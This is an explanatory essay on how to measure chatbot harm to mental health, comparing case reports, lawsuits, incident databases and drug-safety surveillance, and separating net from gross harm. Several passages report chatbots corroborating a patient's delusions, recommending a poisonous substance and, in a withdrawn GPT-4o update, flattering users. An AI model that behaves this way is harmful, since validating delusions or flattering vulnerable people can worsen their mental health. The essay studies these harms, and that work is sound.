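A case report starts from someone who has already been harmed, so it can reveal a problem that affects one user in a million. In a typical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors did not regard the chatbot as the main cause, but concluded that it had contributed to the patient's behaviour and deterioration. They call for long-term population studies to find out how often this happens. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that case reports can suggest a mechanism but can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis.

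A single report is most convincing when the details leave few other explanations. If a chatbot recommends a specific poisonous substance and the person takes it, the transcript and the hospital record are enough to establish the link. Despair and delusion are harder to link to a chatbot because they have many causes, and someone may have lost a job, stopped sleeping and talked to a chatbot in the same month.

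We can't calculate a rate of harm from case reports because nobody knows what share of cases becomes public. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users. If it harms one user in 10,000 and one case in 1,000 is reported, we would expect 120 reports. We would also expect 120 if it harms one user in a million and one case in ten is reported, even though the risk is a hundred times lower. Reports may also multiply after a famous case because families start to look through old conversations.

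Lawsuits are an even more selective sample. They require a severe injury, somebody willing to sue and usually a preserved transcript, so they will miss a person who drifted away from their friends. Each side also presents the messages that help its case. But a court can order a company to hand over complete logs and internal test results, which no case report contains. It can also decide whether a product contributed to one death without knowing how many other deaths the product contributed to.

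Incident databases collect reports from the press and other sources, and can add errors of their own. An entry in the OECD's database, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), presents the Danish records study as an incident in which chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The study made no such claim. The entry's summary, which the database labels as AI-generated, gives the number of patients whose records were searched (54,000) but omits that only 38 seemed to have been harmed. A researcher counting incidents would count this entry as one, although it covers 38 uncertain cases and isn't a new event.

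### What drug safety can and can't teach

Medicine has dealt with rare harm for decades. Most drugs reach the market after trials with a few thousand people, which can't find a side effect that strikes one in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep watching after approval:

1. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects.
2. The regulator looks for drugs with unusually many reports of one problem. If liver failure makes up 2% of reports about one drug and 0.5% of reports about others, the ratio of four is a reason to investigate.
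3. Researchers use prescription and hospital records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't, which gives the number of excess cases.

The first rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States went through this process. Reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants led to its withdrawal in 1999. Follow-up studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and put the risk at about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, a rate that could not have been calculated from the reports alone.

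The reporting stage would be fairly easy to copy for chatbots, but the final stage is much harder because there is no equivalent of a prescription record. Hospital records show which patients received a vaccine and when, but not who talks to ChatGPT. Asking patients after they fall ill would bias the answers, since someone who has just had a breakdown may search their memory harder than a healthy person. Clinicians could reduce this problem by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use, whatever the diagnosis.

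A chatbot also has no fixed dose. Daily use in the trial by Fang and colleagues ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, and a minute spent discussing a recipe is a different exposure from a minute spent discussing suicide. A higher dose isn't always worse. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and weaker with the warmest one. An analyst who expects harm to rise steadily with the dose could miss a real effect.

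Chatbots change too quickly for the usual methods of measuring harm. A pill approved in 2020 still contains the same substance today, whereas a chatbot may change every month under the same name. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, long before a records study could have begun. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Their results may still hold for newer models that flatter people as much, but each update changes the risk researchers are trying to estimate.

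Chatbot companies do have two advantages over drug makers: an exact record of every exposure, and the ability to run randomised A/B tests on millions of people. A hospital trial could not recruit the 1.6 million people per group in the earlier table, but that is about 0.13% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A company could give half of them an untested safeguard a few weeks early with few ethical objections, but it would face many if it deliberately gave some a more dangerous model.

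A company would still need to measure outcomes outside the conversation. More people might mention suicidal thoughts to a kinder model, so the count of such messages could rise even as fewer people were suicidal. Short surveys of both groups would help, though people in crisis may not answer them. Linking users' accounts to their health records, with their consent, would be better, but many would reasonably refuse, and those who consent may differ from those who don't.

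### Net and gross harm

Excess cases measure net harm, which is the harm a chatbot causes minus the harm it prevents. Gross harm counts only the people it makes worse off. Take a million users, of whom 100,000 have nobody else to talk to:

| | Crises caused | Crises prevented | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people with no other support | 50 | 300 | 250 fewer |
| 900,000 people with other support | 250 | 100 | 150 more |
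| Everyone | 300 | 400 | 100 fewer |

A perfect trial of the whole million would find 100 fewer crises with the chatbot, correctly showing that people would be worse off overall if it disappeared. But that net figure doesn't show that 300 people were harmed, or that the chatbot does more harm than good in a group of 900,000. Case reports have the opposite bias. They miss the crises the chatbot prevented, because someone who didn't have a crisis has nothing to report.

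A developer deciding what to fix needs the gross figure, which is the number of crises the chatbot causes. Suppose an update would avoid 200 of those 300 crises but make the chatbot less comforting, so that it prevents 350 crises instead of 400. The net benefit would rise from 100 fewer crises to 250. A company that stopped after finding a net benefit would never look for that update. The gross figure also matters to the people harmed, who gain nothing when the chatbot helps somebody else.

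Evidence of benefit is no stronger than evidence of harm. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials of loneliness with 95 people in each group. The estimated benefit from the AI was 0.67 standard deviations, but the interval ran from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* found that older people's loneliness improved in all ten studies that measured it. However, these results track changes in the same people over time, and people who join a study when they feel lonely often feel better later without any treatment.

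A comparison with people who receive nothing would help settle this. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. This is the right design, but with about 62 people per group, the study could detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

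The Danish records also include 32 patients whose use of chatbots seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about an illness. Subtracting these 32 from the 38 wouldn't give a measure of net harm, because clinicians have more reason to record a problem than a pleasant conversation, and a useful explanation doesn't offset a suicide attempt.

The benefit is probably greatest for people who would otherwise have no help, but general trials provide the least information about them. If one participant in ten has nobody else to talk to, a trial of 1,000 people includes about 50 of them in each group. Among them, it could detect only effects of at least 0.56 standard deviations, larger than those of many established treatments. Researchers would have to recruit such people specifically, for example from waiting lists for therapy, and offer half of them a chatbot while they wait.
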